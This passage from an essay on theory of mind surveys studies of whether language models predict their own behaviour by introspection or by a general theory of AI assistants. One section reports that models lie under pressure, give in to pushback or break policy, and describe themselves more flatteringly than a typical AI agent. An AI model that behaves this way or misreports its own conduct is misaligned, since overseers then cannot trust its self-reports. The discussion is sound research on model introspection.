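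People seem to be less economical. A region on the right side of the human brain, the temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to matching false photographs, and many researchers take this as a sign of machinery devoted to minds. (The arrow in the disc-counting experiment is a reminder that not everything that looks like mindreading in people needs such machinery.)

In Whiten's terms, these models have a variable in the middle, but it stands for any outdated record, whether a belief, a picture or a copied list. That is a better compression than a separate variable for beliefs. The intentional stance therefore adds nothing special at this step, although the model still has to connect Alice's record to what she wants, a plate of tacos. Sahin and colleagues caution that their stories all have a simple structure, and that other parts of the model may be specific to beliefs.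 They did not test the inference of desires, intentions, or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

### Models that predict themselves

Self-prediction tests a different part of the argument, because an agent may be able to predict itself by using its own workings instead of a description. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model for the second letter of the reply it would give to "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would reply "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

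After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 70B answered 48.5 per cent of such questions correctly on new kinds of task. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, answered 31.8 per cent correctly after training on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4 per cent correct against Llama's 36.6. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its predictions partly changed too, matching the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old 21.7 per cent.

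Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by computing the reply internally and then reading off the letter. If so, they predict themselves without a compressed description. As step 3 would lead one to expect, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A single prediction allows enough computation for one short reply, but probably not for a whole story.

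The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted a more general tendency, whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was correct 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does only because the two models are very different. They tested 21 open models, including near-copies that differed only in the random numbers with which training began. They compared each model's answers about which of two sentences is grammatical with the probabilities it assigns to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-copy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from both studies that models do predict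 themselves better than they predict others, because the model predicting and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but that this does not show that models observe their own processing.

That would make self-prediction in models much like mental simulation between similar people, since it works for near-copies too.

Later results are mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour somewhat better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). On some of the 796 items, a model had to guess a particular word of its own reply. The study did not compare near-copies, so Song's objection also applies here. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanation of an answer helps an observer predict that model's further behaviour more than another model's explanation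 does.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a negative result. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the models' own behaviour. Each improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well.

The broadest test so far is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models did such things as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure or breaking a policy, and asked the models to predict these rates. A perfect prediction of which situations are riskier would have a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, before allowing for noise:

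| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
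| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers about themselves were more flattering, with estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those they gave for a typical AI agent. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

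This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson reported about people. The models seem to apply a general theory of AI assistants to themselves, as Carruthers thinks people apply their theory of minds to themselves. This result supports the part of step 6 that says an agent predicts itself the same way it predicts its peers. But the predictions are poor, and the best predictor in the table is a record of what similar systems did, which can be used without attributing beliefs or desires.

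Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they were trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Donald MacKay's scientist had the same problem, because the person changed by believing the prediction.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way around this. They gave a model test questions with a hint attached and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The training labels came from the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour shifted slightly as training went on. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements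 and 63 per cent for refusals. The explanations tracked the new behaviour only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

The model's explanation seems to reuse the computation that produces its answer, so the model probably did not learn a separate description of itself and keep it up to date. When Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one question to another, the changes that altered the model's answer also altered its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a related point about Binder's experiment, which is that a model that simulates its own reply has access to something outsiders lack but need not represent its own states *as* states. Such a model could predict its next short reply without attributing any beliefs to itself.
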